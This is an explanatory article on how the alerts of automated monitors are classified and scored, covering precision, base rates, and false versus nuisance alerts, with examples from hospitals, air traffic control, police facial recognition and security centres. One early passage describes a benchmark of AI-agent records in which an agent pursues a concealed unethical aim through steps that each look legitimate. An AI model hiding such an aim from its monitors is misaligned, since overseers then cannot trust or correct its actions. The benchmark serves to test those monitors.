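# False and nuisance alerts: how to classify and score the output of automated monitors

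## What a monitor does and how its results are counted

An automated monitor watches a stream of data and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Hospitals use monitors on patients, air traffic control centres on radar tracks, companies on their computer networks, and developers of AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own) on what the agents do. A monitor can be a single fixed rule or an AI model trained on past cases. The operator is the person or AI agent whose activity the monitor watches. The responder is the person who receives the alert and has to decide what to do. Sometimes the operator and responder are the same person.

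Many alerts are needless. Some are false, because the data or the monitor's logic was wrong and the reported condition did not exist. Others are nuisances, because the monitor applied its rules correctly but the people involved had intended the reported condition or were already handling it. People divide the same count of needless alerts by different totals, give the results the same name, and reach opposite conclusions about the same monitor.

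### From sensor to response

A pulse oximeter, the clip on a hospital patient's finger, has the usual parts of a monitor. A sensor in the clip measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying, and the device turns that measurement into a continuously updated number. A rule triggers an alarm when the number drops below a threshold, say 90%, and a nurse then checks the patient and decides whether to act. Most medical alarms work this way, according to OpenAnesthesia's *Clinical Alarms and Alarm Fatigue*, a reference article for anaesthetists.

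More elaborate monitors follow the same steps but replace the rule in the middle. Some British police forces use live facial recognition to look for wanted people in a crowd. Software converts each passing face to a numerical template, computes how similar it is to the templates on a watchlist, and produces an alert if the similarity score is above a threshold. An officer then compares the two images, a step that the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls adjudication, and decides whether to approach the person.

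A monitor's alerts depend on what people do, regardless of what they intend. OpenAnesthesia gives the example of staff who deliberately disconnect a patient from the ventilator to turn the patient over, which sets off the disconnection alarm. The alarm is correct because the tube is off, but the machine does not measure whether someone meant to disconnect it.

Here the operator is at the bedside and can silence the alarm. The difficulty is worse when the operator has something to hide. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors of AI agents, consists of 1,000 paired records in which an agent does the same task with and without a concealed unethical aim. In a university admissions case, the agent publishes criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants would suit which professors. Each step is legitimate on its own, but together they can also lay the groundwork for picking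 candidates in advance.

### Four outcomes and four rates

To score a monitor, someone has to establish whether a hazard was present in each case, then compare that with whether the monitor raised an alert. Each comparison has four possible outcomes.

| | Hazard present | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The alarm in the example above is a hit if "hazard" in the column headings means that the ventilator tube is off, but a false alarm if it means that the patient is in danger and nobody is attending to it. The counts below use the narrower meaning, a hazard that needs attention and is not already getting it, so the false-alarm cell holds every needless alert, whether false or a nuisance.

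Four rates follow from the table:

| Rate | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits / (hits + misses) | sensitivity, recall |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) | false positive rate |
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | positive predictive value |
| Base rate | (hits + misses) / all cases | prevalence |

CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, illustrates the arithmetic with an invented year of rain forecasts: 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct rejections. Rain fell on 105 of the 365 days, a base rate of 29%. The forecasters correctly predicted rain on 82 of those days, a hit rate of 78%. They wrongly forecast rain on 38 of the 260 dry days, a false-alarm rate of 15%. It rained on 82 of the 120 days for which they forecast rain, a precision of 68%.

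The hit rate and the false-alarm rate each stay inside one column of the table. Precision runs across a row and mixes the columns, so it depends on how many cases each column contains. Writing *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

Precision is easier to measure than the hit rate, because anyone who checks every alert can calculate it from the log. Misses leave no entry there, so measuring the hit rate requires a test in which someone knows the right answers beforehand. For facial recognition, the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) accepts only one method, which is to put police officers or staff on a special watchlist, send them past the camera, and count how often the system picks them out.

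### One million sessions

Suppose a company monitors 1,000,000 sessions on its computer system, and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 95% of the harmful sessions (its hit rate) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| **No alert** | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

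Precision is 95 / 10,094, or about 0.9%. A responder has to open roughly 106 alerts for every harmful session found.

Even a perfect hit rate would add only five hits and raise precision from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the monitor could raise only 95 false alarms alongside its 95 hits. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.0095% across the 999,900 harmless sessions, roughly a hundredth of the current rate.

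Overall accuracy, the share of all sessions that the monitor classifies correctly, does not show the problem. It is 99.0% here, but a monitor that never raised an alert would score 99.99%.

Precision can also change while the monitor stays exactly as it was. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, only the base rate differs between these rows:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
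| 5% | 83% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.05% | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases will therefore measure a precision of 99% and may deliver a product with a precision of 0.9%. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, found this fault in existing collections of phishing websites (fake pages built to steal passwords), whose unrealistic base rates make detectors look better than they are. They built test sets at five base rates from 5% down to 0.05%. Across that range, the precision of the monitor in the example would fall from 83% to 4.5%.

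Composite scores can also hide a high share of false alarms when attacks are rare. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) compared detectors for cryptojacking, the hijacking of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. On a dataset with few attacks, one family of models reached a weighted F1 of about 0.97. F1 combines precision and hit rate into one number. The weighted version averages the F1 scores for attacks and harmless events in proportion to how common each is, so the score mostly reflected performance on harmless events. Precision on attacks was 0.43, so about 57% of the flagged events were false alarms, and F1 for attacks alone was 0.59. On another dataset, where attacks and harmless events were about equally common, the weighted F1 and the F1 for attacks were nearly equal.

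### Axelsson's argument

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins to computer systems. The paper starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they overlook how rare the condition is.

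Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so the base rate of intrusions is 2 in 100,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the system raises about one false alarm a day. A detector that catches both intrusions then has a precision of 66%, and one with a hit rate of 0.7 has a precision of 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the system raises about a hundred false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision drops to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions.

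The formula is Bayes' theorem, which nobody disputes, but the demand for a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 depends on inputs that Axelsson called subjective. Figures on how often intrusions happened were hard to get. The model has one kind of intrusion, one yes-or-no decision per event, and a fixed ten records per event. Axelsson conceded that it fits less well when an impostor uses a stolen identity and leaves traces in far more than ten records.

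The required false-alarm rate also depends on a guess about how people respond to false alarms. A security officer with other duties could in principle check a hundred alarms a day, but Axelsson believed the officer would soon learn to ignore them all. No one had run the experiment in computer security, so he relied on studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and similar settings, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. If checking an alert takes little effort and the responder stays diligent, a precision of 2% may be tolerable, and the false-alarm rate can be higher.

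The warning still applies. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still had no clear idea what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

### Two numbers under one name

So far, "false-alarm rate" has meant the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert. Many writers instead use it to mean the share of alerts that are needless, which is one minus precision. In the example of the million sessions, the first rate is 1% and the second is 99.1%.

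Axelsson also made this mistake, defining the rate as a share of harmless events but using it a page later for a share of alarms, in the remark that "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms" would be intolerable. Weather forecasters have separate terms, "false alarm rate" for the share of dry days (15% in CAWCR's example) and "false alarm ratio" for the share of rain forecasts (32%), but the two are easy to confuse. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) is a published correction by researchers who had confused them in their own earlier work. They checked the journals of the American Meteorological Society from 2001 to 2007 and found 26 articles that used the terms, 10 of them inconsistently with the accepted definitions. They advised stating in each paper how the figure is calculated.

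Medical papers usually count alarms. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* cites an observational study that logged 2,942 alarms over 298 hours in an intensive care unit. Of these, 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were true and mattered. Precision was therefore 8%, or 14% if the irrelevant ones count as hits. *Single-modal and multi-modal false arrhythmia alarm reduction* puts "the rate of false alarms" in intensive care at almost 90%, which must also be a share of alarms. If it were a share of the time that patients were fine, the monitors would be sounding for nine-tenths of that time.

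In London, the choice of which total to divide false alerts by has become a political dispute. At Oxford Circus in February 2020, police cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) points out that the police method gives an error rate of 0.081%, although 87.5% of the alerts were wrong, and accuses the police of misrepresenting the technology. The police figure follows the official College of Policing definition, which divides false alerts by everyone who walks past the camera. This is nearly the textbook false-alarm rate, since hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist. That rate is a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged. The campaigners are right that an officer who has just received an alert can't use it to judge how far to trust the alert.

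Press reports add to the confusion. The South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the "rate of false alerts" fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 87.5% is a share of alerts, the seven in eight from Oxford Circus. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports a "false alert rate" of 0.0003% for the year to September 2025, which is a share of faces, based on ten false alerts in more than three million.

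Deployments led to 962 arrests that year, none of them on a false alert. If each arrest followed a correct alert, precision was about 99%. The British Transport Police then ran a trial at busy London stations that scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, as Big Brother Watch reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false-alarm rate was also 0.0003%, but precision was zero. A single alert is very little evidence of how precise the system is, and the counts don't show whether no wanted person passed the station cameras or the cameras missed the ones who did.

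## Genuine, nuisance and false alerts

The tables so far have put every needless alert in one cell, regardless of cause. That is enough to calculate precision, but not to decide what to repair. When heavy rain shows up on an airport's ground radar as an aircraft, an engineer has to improve the data. But if the radar correctly shows two aircraft close together and their pilots can see each other, a better radar would produce the same alert. Most fields that rely on monitors have separate words for these two cases, but the boundary between them varies by field.

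### Where different fields draw the line

EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, defines "false" and "nuisance" alerts in its guidelines for short term conflict alert, a monitor that warns controllers when two aircraft are getting too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, defines the alerts of a similar monitor for runways in its *Pilot/Controller Glossary*. The US Department of Energy has short glossary entries, *False Alarm* and *Nuisance Alarm*, for sensors that guard buildings against intruders. Munoz (2020), in *What's New*, announced the labels that staff must choose from when they close a case in Azure Sentinel, a Microsoft product that tracks computer security incidents.

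| Source | Nuisance | False |
|---|---|---|
| EUROCONTROL | Correct under the rule set but operationally inappropriate | Corresponds to no situation that needs attention or action, as with split tracks and radar reflections |
| FAA, runways | A known and approved operation; an aircraft not intending to use the runway; inaccurate cooperative surveillance data | A false target; an echo from rain; software that departs from its specification |
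| Department of Energy | The sensor responds to a known stimulus unrelated to intrusion, such as wind | The specific cause is unknown, but is neither an attempt to defeat the system nor a breach of procedure |
| Munoz | "Benign positive": suspicious but expected | Incorrect alert logic, or inaccurate data |

EUROCONTROL separates false alerts from nuisance alerts by whether the situation meets the alerting rules. An alert is false if the situation does not meet them. For example, a split track makes the system display one aircraft as two, and the monitor can then raise a conflict alert between the aircraft and its duplicate. An alert is a nuisance if two real aircraft meet every condition in the rules but the controller has no use for the warning.

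The literal definition of a false alert also covers nuisance alerts, because an operationally inappropriate alert does not correspond to a situation that needs attention. Only the examples show that "false" refers to bad data. Part I of the EUROCONTROL guidelines, which covers the concept and the requirements, calls a conflict "operationally relevant" when the adopted rule set and optimisation strategy cover it. This does little to help classify an alert that the rule set covers but the controller does not want.

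The FAA's runway monitor, the safety logic system, predicts the paths of aircraft and vehicles and sounds an alarm when it projects a collision. The glossary lists five outcomes instead of the usual four because it divides false alarms into false alerts and nuisance alerts. A correct alarm is called an "alert", and it warns of two real tracks heading for an imminent collision, an aircraft using a closed runway, or an aircraft arriving on a taxiway. A "valid non-alert" is a correct silence, and an "invalid non-alert" is a silence when the system should have sounded an alarm.

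The glossary defines both kinds of silence relative to the design specification and the system's parameters. If two vehicles collided in a way the parameters did not cover, the silence would count as valid, but anyone measuring a hit rate would count it as a miss.

Two of the FAA's nuisance clauses depend on facts that radar does not measure. One covers approved procedures such as "land and hold short", in which a landing aircraft stops before a crossing runway that another aircraft may be using. The other covers helicopters, pipeline patrols and similar flights that pass over the runway but whose pilots do not intend to use it.

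The Department of Energy distinguishes nuisance alarms from false alarms by whether anyone knows the cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes the same approach. It defines a nuisance alarm as one caused by a change that the system was designed to detect but that poses no security threat, and adds "reason known" in brackets. An alarm can therefore change class after it is recorded. A guard who finds nothing at the fence records a false alarm, but if a colleague later works out that the wind was shaking a loose panel, it becomes a nuisance alarm. A site could therefore reduce its count of false alarms by investigating more thoroughly, even if its sensors and total number of alarms stayed the same.

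The Department of Energy's definition of a false alarm is also hard to apply because it requires that the cause be unknown but not an attempt to defeat the system. Guards who don't know the cause can rarely rule out an intruder with certainty. The department adds that false alarms can point to component failures, loose connections or power faults. But once a technician traces an alarm to a loose connection, its cause is known, and since a loose connection isn't a stimulus like wind, the alarm seems to be neither a false alarm nor a nuisance alarm. Microsoft's list avoids the problem by including a fifth label, "Undetermined", alongside the true, benign and two false-positive ones.

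Hospital researchers more often ask whether an alarm was actionable, meaning that it required a clinician to do something for the patient. This is a stricter test than whether the alarm was true. The intensive-care study of 2,942 alarms, for example, included true alarms that were clinically irrelevant. It is also stricter than EUROCONTROL's definition of an alert, which covers situations that need attention *or* action. If a patient's oxygen level dips and a nurse comes over, watches it recover and leaves, the alarm deserved attention but led to no treatment. Researchers will call it non-actionable if they count treatments, but useful if they count visits.

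In refineries, chemical plants and other process industries, the alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 calls an alarm a nuisance if it sounds excessively or unnecessarily, or if it fails to clear after the operator has responded correctly. An engineer can find many of these alarms without asking what anyone intended, by searching the alarm log for those that switch on and off many times a minute or have stayed on for days. However, the definition groups together alarms with different causes. A noisy sensor and a badly chosen threshold can both make an alarm switch on and off repeatedly, but only the noisy sensor gives false readings.

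### Benign positives and benign triggers

Before April 2020, staff closing a case in Sentinel could record only a true positive or a false positive. A new list of classifications then added "benign positive", for activity that is suspicious but expected. An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site describes it as a real but not malicious action, such as a penetration test, in which an organisation has someone attack its own systems to find weaknesses. Under the announcement of the list, two users asked how "incorrect alert logic" differed from "inaccurate data", and another asked which label meant "that's totally OK, there's a support ticket for this action".

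The lack of a category for nuisance alerts had been distorting how people talked about security tools. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks and respond to alerts. One analyst said that 99% of the alarms at work were false positives. Another interviewee used the term "benign trigger" for an alarm where "the condition is perfectly matched" but the circumstances are legitimate. A third described a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, a software platform. The rule works, but it produces many alerts because many companies deliberately run old versions that other systems depend on.

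Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers and did not measure how well the technology performed. This would help to explain why academics had treated false positives as a serious problem when the analysts interviewed by Kokulu and colleagues did not. People who use "false positive" for every alert that led to no action will report far more of them than people who reserve the term for a tool's mistakes.

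The evidence for "mostly" is weak, though. It comes from experienced analysts' accounts of their work, and nobody in the study counted alerts. The survey even provides slight evidence against it, since 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, which the question defined as detections "when there was not actually a security event". That wording describes false alerts, although some respondents may have included benign triggers.

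Alert counts are available for one centre, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million of its network alerts in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* They distinguished true attacks, which succeeded, from attack attempts, which failed. They reserved "false positive" for harmless activity that a monitor wrongly flags as an attack, and used "benign trigger" for a correct match with a legitimate explanation. Two of the centre's analysts then helped them review the alert categories and write rules that flagged only clear benign triggers.

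Of the roughly 14.4 million alerts from 2020 to 2022, at least 49% were benign triggers and 27% were attack attempts. The remaining 24% were never explained, so any strictly false alerts must be among them. Benign triggers therefore made up between about half and three-quarters of the total. True attacks accounted for about 0.01% of alerts over the full four years. The centre runs an open network used by researchers worldwide, so a company behind a firewall might see quite different proportions.

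The benign triggers included very different kinds of events. About 2.7 million came from outside firms that the centre had hired for penetration tests and audits. Another 1.4 million arose mainly because partner organisations' websites ran on the centre's own machines, a pattern that can also indicate a break-in. A further 2.55 million were status messages, reporting that the monitoring tool had failed to log something, that ended up in the same stream as the alerts. They involved no suspicious behaviour, with or without a business reason.

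### Seven kinds of nuisance alert

Security teams arrived at one extra category. Air traffic researchers had already produced a longer list. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, studied conflict alerts and low-altitude warnings for the FAA, and their field data suggested that most were needless. They start from a model case. A controller is busy and has overlooked a developing hazard, or has underestimated it. The alert draws the controller's attention, the controller gives an instruction, the pilot follows it, and the hazard ends. Alerts that depart from this sequence are nuisances, of seven kinds:

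- *No action necessary.* The aircraft would have stayed apart anyway. Two aircraft fly towards the same navigation point, for example, and the monitor projects both courses forward without knowing that one of them will turn 20 degrees left in 12 seconds.
- *Already addressing it.* A controller notices that an aircraft is too low, starts talking to the pilot, and then the low-altitude warning goes off. It can delay or garble the instruction that would have ended the hazard.
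- *Somebody else's problem.* The hazard has no bearing on this controller's sector, but the alert still flashes or sounds there.
- *Obnoxious.* The alert is louder, brighter or longer than it needs to be, or seems more urgent than the situation is. In the 1990s, accident investigators discovered that someone at an FAA facility had muted the low-altitude warning speaker with paper and masking tape.
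- *Using other types of separation.* The controller is keeping the aircraft apart by visual contact or diverging courses, and the monitor checks only their distance on radar. Sometimes the only record of the arrangement is on a paper strip.
- *Repeat.* The controller has already acted, or has decided that no action is necessary, and the alert comes back. Noise in the radar data often causes this in borderline cases.
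- *Surveillance or tracking error.* The display shows an aircraft where none exists, or shows one aircraft as two.

Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that "nuisance alert" and "false alert" are not interchangeable, but they classify alerts caused by tracking errors as both. These alerts are false because one of the targets does not exist, and they are nuisances because they take up attention and require no action. Their nuisance category includes false alerts, whereas EUROCONTROL's excludes them because it requires a nuisance alert to be correctly generated.

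The two definitions give different nuisance counts. Suppose a control centre has 100 needless alerts in a week, 20 of them false alerts caused by tracking errors. It has 80 nuisance alerts by EUROCONTROL's definition and 100 by the FAA report's. Adding the false alerts to the FAA report's count would count them twice and give a total of 120.

### Three questions that sort an alert

Much of the disagreement disappears if whoever reviews an alert asks three questions in order and stops at the first "no":

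1. Did the reported condition exist? If not, the alert is false.
2. Was the condition hazardous? If not, the alert is a nuisance.
3. Did the responder learn anything new that was theirs to deal with? If not, the alert is a nuisance. If so, it is genuine.

The last question follows a design principle that Allendoerfer and colleagues set out, that an effective alert tells people something they do not already know. Applied to their own list, the questions give these results:

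| Kind | Condition existed? | Hazardous? | Anything new to deal with? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action necessary | Yes | No | | Nuisance |
| Already addressing it | Yes | Yes | No | Nuisance |
| Somebody else's problem | Yes | Yes | No | Nuisance for this controller |
| Obnoxious | Yes | Yes | Yes | Genuine, but badly presented |
| Using other types of separation | Yes | No | | Nuisance |
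| Repeat | Yes | Yes or no | No | Nuisance |
| Surveillance or tracking error | No | | | False |

"Obnoxious" does not belong with the rest. A deafening alarm about a hazard the controller had overlooked is a genuine alert that is too loud, and changing the rules that trigger it would be the wrong fix. Whether an alert is "somebody else's problem" depends on who receives it. The same conflict alert may be a nuisance at one desk and a necessary warning at the next, so a reviewer has to ask the third question separately for each responder.

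A reviewer can classify an alert as genuine, nuisance or false only after settling what condition it reports. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed an analyst whose customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a fold-down side table. In the database language SQL, "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table of data, and attackers try to slip such commands into web forms, a technique called SQL injection. Each sale of a drop table triggered an SQL injection alarm. The alarm was a nuisance if the reported condition is that the words "drop table" appeared in the traffic, since they did, but false if the condition is an SQL injection, since none occurred.

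It is better to judge an alert against the condition shown on the responder's screen, because that is what the responder has to believe or doubt. The alarm was labelled as an injection, so it was false, and the fault was in the monitor's logic. An alert labelled "outdated Java" is true whenever the software is outdated. A fence shaken by the wind produces a false alert if the screen shows "intruder" and a nuisance alert if it shows "movement at fence". One drawback is that even a poor monitor will hardly ever raise a false alert on this test if it gives everything a vague label such as "suspicious activity".

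Alerts caused by bad radar data are harder to classify, because the FAA's glossary splits them between false and nuisance. Alerts from false targets and rain echoes are false, but an alert from "inaccurate cooperative surveillance data" is a nuisance. Cooperative surveillance relies on signals from equipment on the aircraft. Suppose such a signal places an aircraft on the runway when it is waiting beside it. The aircraft is real, which may be why the glossary treats this case differently from a false target, and the safety logic responded correctly to the position it received. But the reported obstruction did not exist, so the alert is false by the first question. Classifying it that way directs the complaint to the people responsible for the surveillance data, who can act on it.

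An alert also counts as a nuisance when aircraft are converging and the warning comes in time, but the controller is already resolving the conflict. A different objection applies here, which is that the monitor's score depends partly on how alert the controller is. Suppose ten real conflicts in a week all trigger alerts. The monitor is credited with two genuine alerts if the controller is already dealing with eight of the conflicts, but with eight if the controller has noticed only two.

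This is a reason to count such alerts separately, not to call them genuine. They show that the monitor can detect conflicts, which matters when the controller misses one, but they also interrupt a controller who is already fixing the problem. Allendoerfer and colleagues accept that redundant information can sometimes help, but they think reducing it is usually better design. A reviewer who groups these alerts with those about harmless situations loses the evidence of detection, while counting them as hits hides the interruptions.

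Failed attacks are similar. Alahmadi and colleagues do not class alerts about them with benign triggers, because the activity is hostile. At the Illinois centre, however, a router has automatically blocked many of the attackers since 2020. If the block has worked, the analyst has nothing left to do, so the alert is a nuisance by the third question, like the alert about a conflict that a controller is already resolving. An identical-looking alert is genuine if the attacker has found a way in that the router does not cover.

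The difficulty with a benign positive is that it is known to be harmless only in hindsight. The answer on Microsoft's site describes someone who raises their own access rights to install a legitimate change, and adds that in most scenarios an organisation would want to know about elevated access. The condition existed and was harmless, so by the second question the alert is a nuisance. But the responder had to investigate to learn that it was harmless, and the next person to do the same thing may be a thief. Whether to keep the rule depends on all the cases it catches, including the rare ones that matter, and the nuisance label describes only how one of them turned out.

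Alerts are sometimes hard to classify even in hindsight. Yang and colleagues ranked the sources of attack attempts at the Illinois centre by the number of days each had been active. The most persistent, active for 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the centre's own security team had set up outside the network to test the blocking router. The researchers also found 384 internal addresses that had been scanning other machines. They confirmed that some of these were web crawlers, or scanners that other parts of the institution had installed without properly informing the security team.

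An analyst in the study by Alahmadi and colleagues had a similar experience. The team noticed a huge amount of ICMP traffic, the messages that computers use to check whether other machines are reachable. They asked the networking team, who sat next to them but had no idea what it was. The cause was a new security tool that nobody had mentioned. In each of these cases, the data was accurate and the monitor applied its rules correctly. Somebody knew the answer to the second question, but the reviewers had to find that person.

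### The million sessions again

In the example of the million sessions, the monitor raised 95 hits and 9,999 needless alerts. Suppose each alert carries the label "unusually large download". All 95 hits did involve unusually large downloads. So did 9,000 of the needless alerts, where someone was perhaps making a backup or moving files to a new computer. The other 999 came from a logging fault that counted the same files twice.

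| | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 95 | 0.9% |
| Nuisance | 9,000 | 89.2% |
| False | 999 | 9.9% |
| **Total** | 10,094 | 100% |

Of the 10,094 alerts, 9,095 (90%) were correct under the monitor's rules, but only 95 (0.9%) were useful. The vendor can truthfully advertise the 90% figure, even though 99% of the alerts waste the time of an analyst who has to open them all.

The split also shows where to spend effort. Repairing the logs and eliminating all 999 false alerts would raise precision only from 0.94% to 1.04%, while recognising the 9,000 legitimate downloads would raise it to 8.7% even without log repairs. The labels need checking as well, because their wording determines which alerts count as false. If the same alerts had read "data theft", all 9,999 alerts on harmless sessions would have been false, and the reported condition would have existed in only 0.9% of flagged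 sessions. A vendor could raise that figure to 90% by changing the label from "data theft" to "unusually large download", without changing which sessions the monitor flags.

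## Judging alerts when the intention is unknown

Sorting alerts into genuine, nuisance and false depends on knowing whether the reported condition was hazardous, and often a reviewer can't tell even with a complete recording. Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other, an alert sounds, one of them turns, and they pass at a safe distance. The alert may have prevented a collision by prompting the turn, or the pilot may have been about to turn anyway.

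### The missing outcome

The problem arises in four steps:

1. An alert about a coming hazard is genuine only if harm would have followed, or was at least likely, had nobody acted.
2. When harm looks likely, people usually act.
3. Once they have acted, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.
4. The outcome that would settle the label is therefore missing for most of the alerts that matter.

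Air traffic researchers define conflicts and false alerts by what would happen if nobody acted. For Allendoerfer and colleagues, a conflict is present if two aircraft will lose separation (come closer than the rules allow) unless someone acts. Tang's *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, a NASA study of a prototype alerting system, defines a false alert as a predicted loss of separation that would not happen even if controllers and pilots did nothing. Tang considers it inappropriate to speak of missed alerts when testing the prototype on real traffic, because nobody ever knows the true trajectories.

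Plans complicate the definition, because "had nobody acted" can mean two things. In the earlier example, two aircraft are heading for the same navigation point, and one is due to turn in 12 seconds. They will come too close if "nobody acted" means that both fly straight on, but not if it means that everyone carries on as planned. The second meaning is more useful, since a controller needs to hear only about hazards that the plan doesn't take care of. But the plan may exist only in the controller's head. If the controller intends to order the turn but hasn't yet done so, the turn is both the plan and the action that prevents the harm. A recording of an aircraft turning after an alert doesn't show whether the controller had already decided on the turn.

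Reviewers therefore use substitutes for the missing outcome, such as whether harm followed, whether anyone responded, how long the alert lasted, or what experts and operators say about it.

### An FAA study of 785 alerts

In 2006, after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, FAA managers asked for a study of how controllers respond to alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues collected alert logs, mostly covering about a week, from five en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near them. The logs contained 36,705 conflict alerts and 11,744 low-altitude warnings. The team could not examine them all, so for each facility they mainly picked the sectors and hours with the most alerts and asked for recordings of radio and telephone calls.

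Analysts listened to the five minutes before and after each alert and transcribed or summarised what controllers and pilots said about the aircraft involved. Most tapes had a time code, so the analysts could tell whether a controller had spoken before or after the alert. They discarded an alert if the aircraft was probably on another controller's frequency at the time, because that controller might have responded on a tape they did not have. This left 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings. Two of the terminal facilities supplied no usable recordings, so these alerts came from 20 facilities.

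A response could be an instruction to turn or climb, an advisory to a pilot about nearby traffic, or a call to another controller. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en-route conflict alerts and 44% of the terminal ones. When they did respond, they responded before the alert 67% of the time for conflicts and 68% of the time for low-altitude warnings.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts and 87–97% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances or unnecessary. They don't show the calculation, but their figures come out if the unanswered alerts are one part and 67% or 68% of the answered ones are the other:

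| | Alerts | No response | Response before the alert | Nuisance or unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En-route conflict alerts | 231 | 62% | 25% | 87% |
| Terminal conflict alerts | 376 | 44% | 37% | 81% |
| En-route low-altitude warnings | 46 | 91% | 6% | 97% |
| Terminal low-altitude warnings | 132 | 61% | 26% | 87% |

The calculation is rough. The 67% is a share of aircraft, not of alerts, and it pools en-route and terminal traffic. Controllers also often called a pilot again to check that he had seen the other aircraft, and for 56 aircraft the first such repeat call came after the alert. Some of these alerts may have prompted a useful second call, yet the estimate counts them as unnecessary if the first call came before the alert.

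### Harm, duration and silence

The crudest substitute is to check whether harm followed the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues sampled hours that contained 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude warnings, and checked the FAA's database for those hours. None of the alerts had led to an operational error, which is a loss of separation caused by a controller. If harm were the label, all these alerts would be classed as needless and the monitor's precision would be zero. The bias also grows as controllers improve, because they prevent more of the outcomes that would have counted in the monitor's favour.

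Duration is easier to measure, since it needs no voice recordings. Earlier research found that an exchange between controller and pilot about a manoeuvre takes 10.8 seconds on average, and that an aircraft set up for landing needs 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. Allendoerfer and colleagues concluded that a response needs at least 20 seconds to take effect, so if an alert ends sooner without an operational error, something other than a response to it must have ended it. Radar updates arrive every 12 seconds en route and every 4.8 seconds near airports. To be conservative, they applied the rule only to alerts lasting one update en route or up to three near airports. These made up 31% of conflict alerts en route and 36% of those near airports.

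A short alert can concern a real hazard. If a controller spots a conflict and orders a turn, the alert may start as the aircraft begins to turn and end once the radar registers the new course. The 20-second rule correctly shows that the alert didn't cause the turn, but not that the aircraft were safe. A long alert isn't necessarily genuine either, because military aircraft often fly so close together, or so near the ground, that they set off an alert for much of the flight.

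The estimate depends most heavily on controllers' silence, but a silent controller may have overlooked the alert. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2006) cites 11 accidents as cause for concern about whether controllers notice and respond to imminent hazards. In ten, aircraft apparently flew into the ground under control, and the other was a mid-air collision. The aviation news outlet AIN (2006) reported that in several of the accidents the software gave timely warnings but controllers failed to issue proper safety alerts. One was the crash of a Learjet into mountainous terrain in October 2004, which killed all five people aboard.

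But a missing response is better evidence than this objection suggests, because the recording then shows what happens when the controller doesn't act, which can't be observed when the controller does. None of the study's 433 unanswered alerts led to an operational error, whether the controller had judged the situation safe or never looked. Allendoerfer and colleagues would not have classed the Learjet alert as a nuisance, because their rule requires both no response and no error.

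The rule goes wrong when a controller overlooks a similar warning and the aircraft happens to clear the mountain. An alert about a situation with a one-in-ten chance of ending in a crash is worth having every time, even though nine out of ten such situations will end well. Even with no errors in 433 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.7% (one in 144) at the 95% confidence level. A much lower rate would still matter at facilities that logged more than 48,000 alerts in roughly a week.

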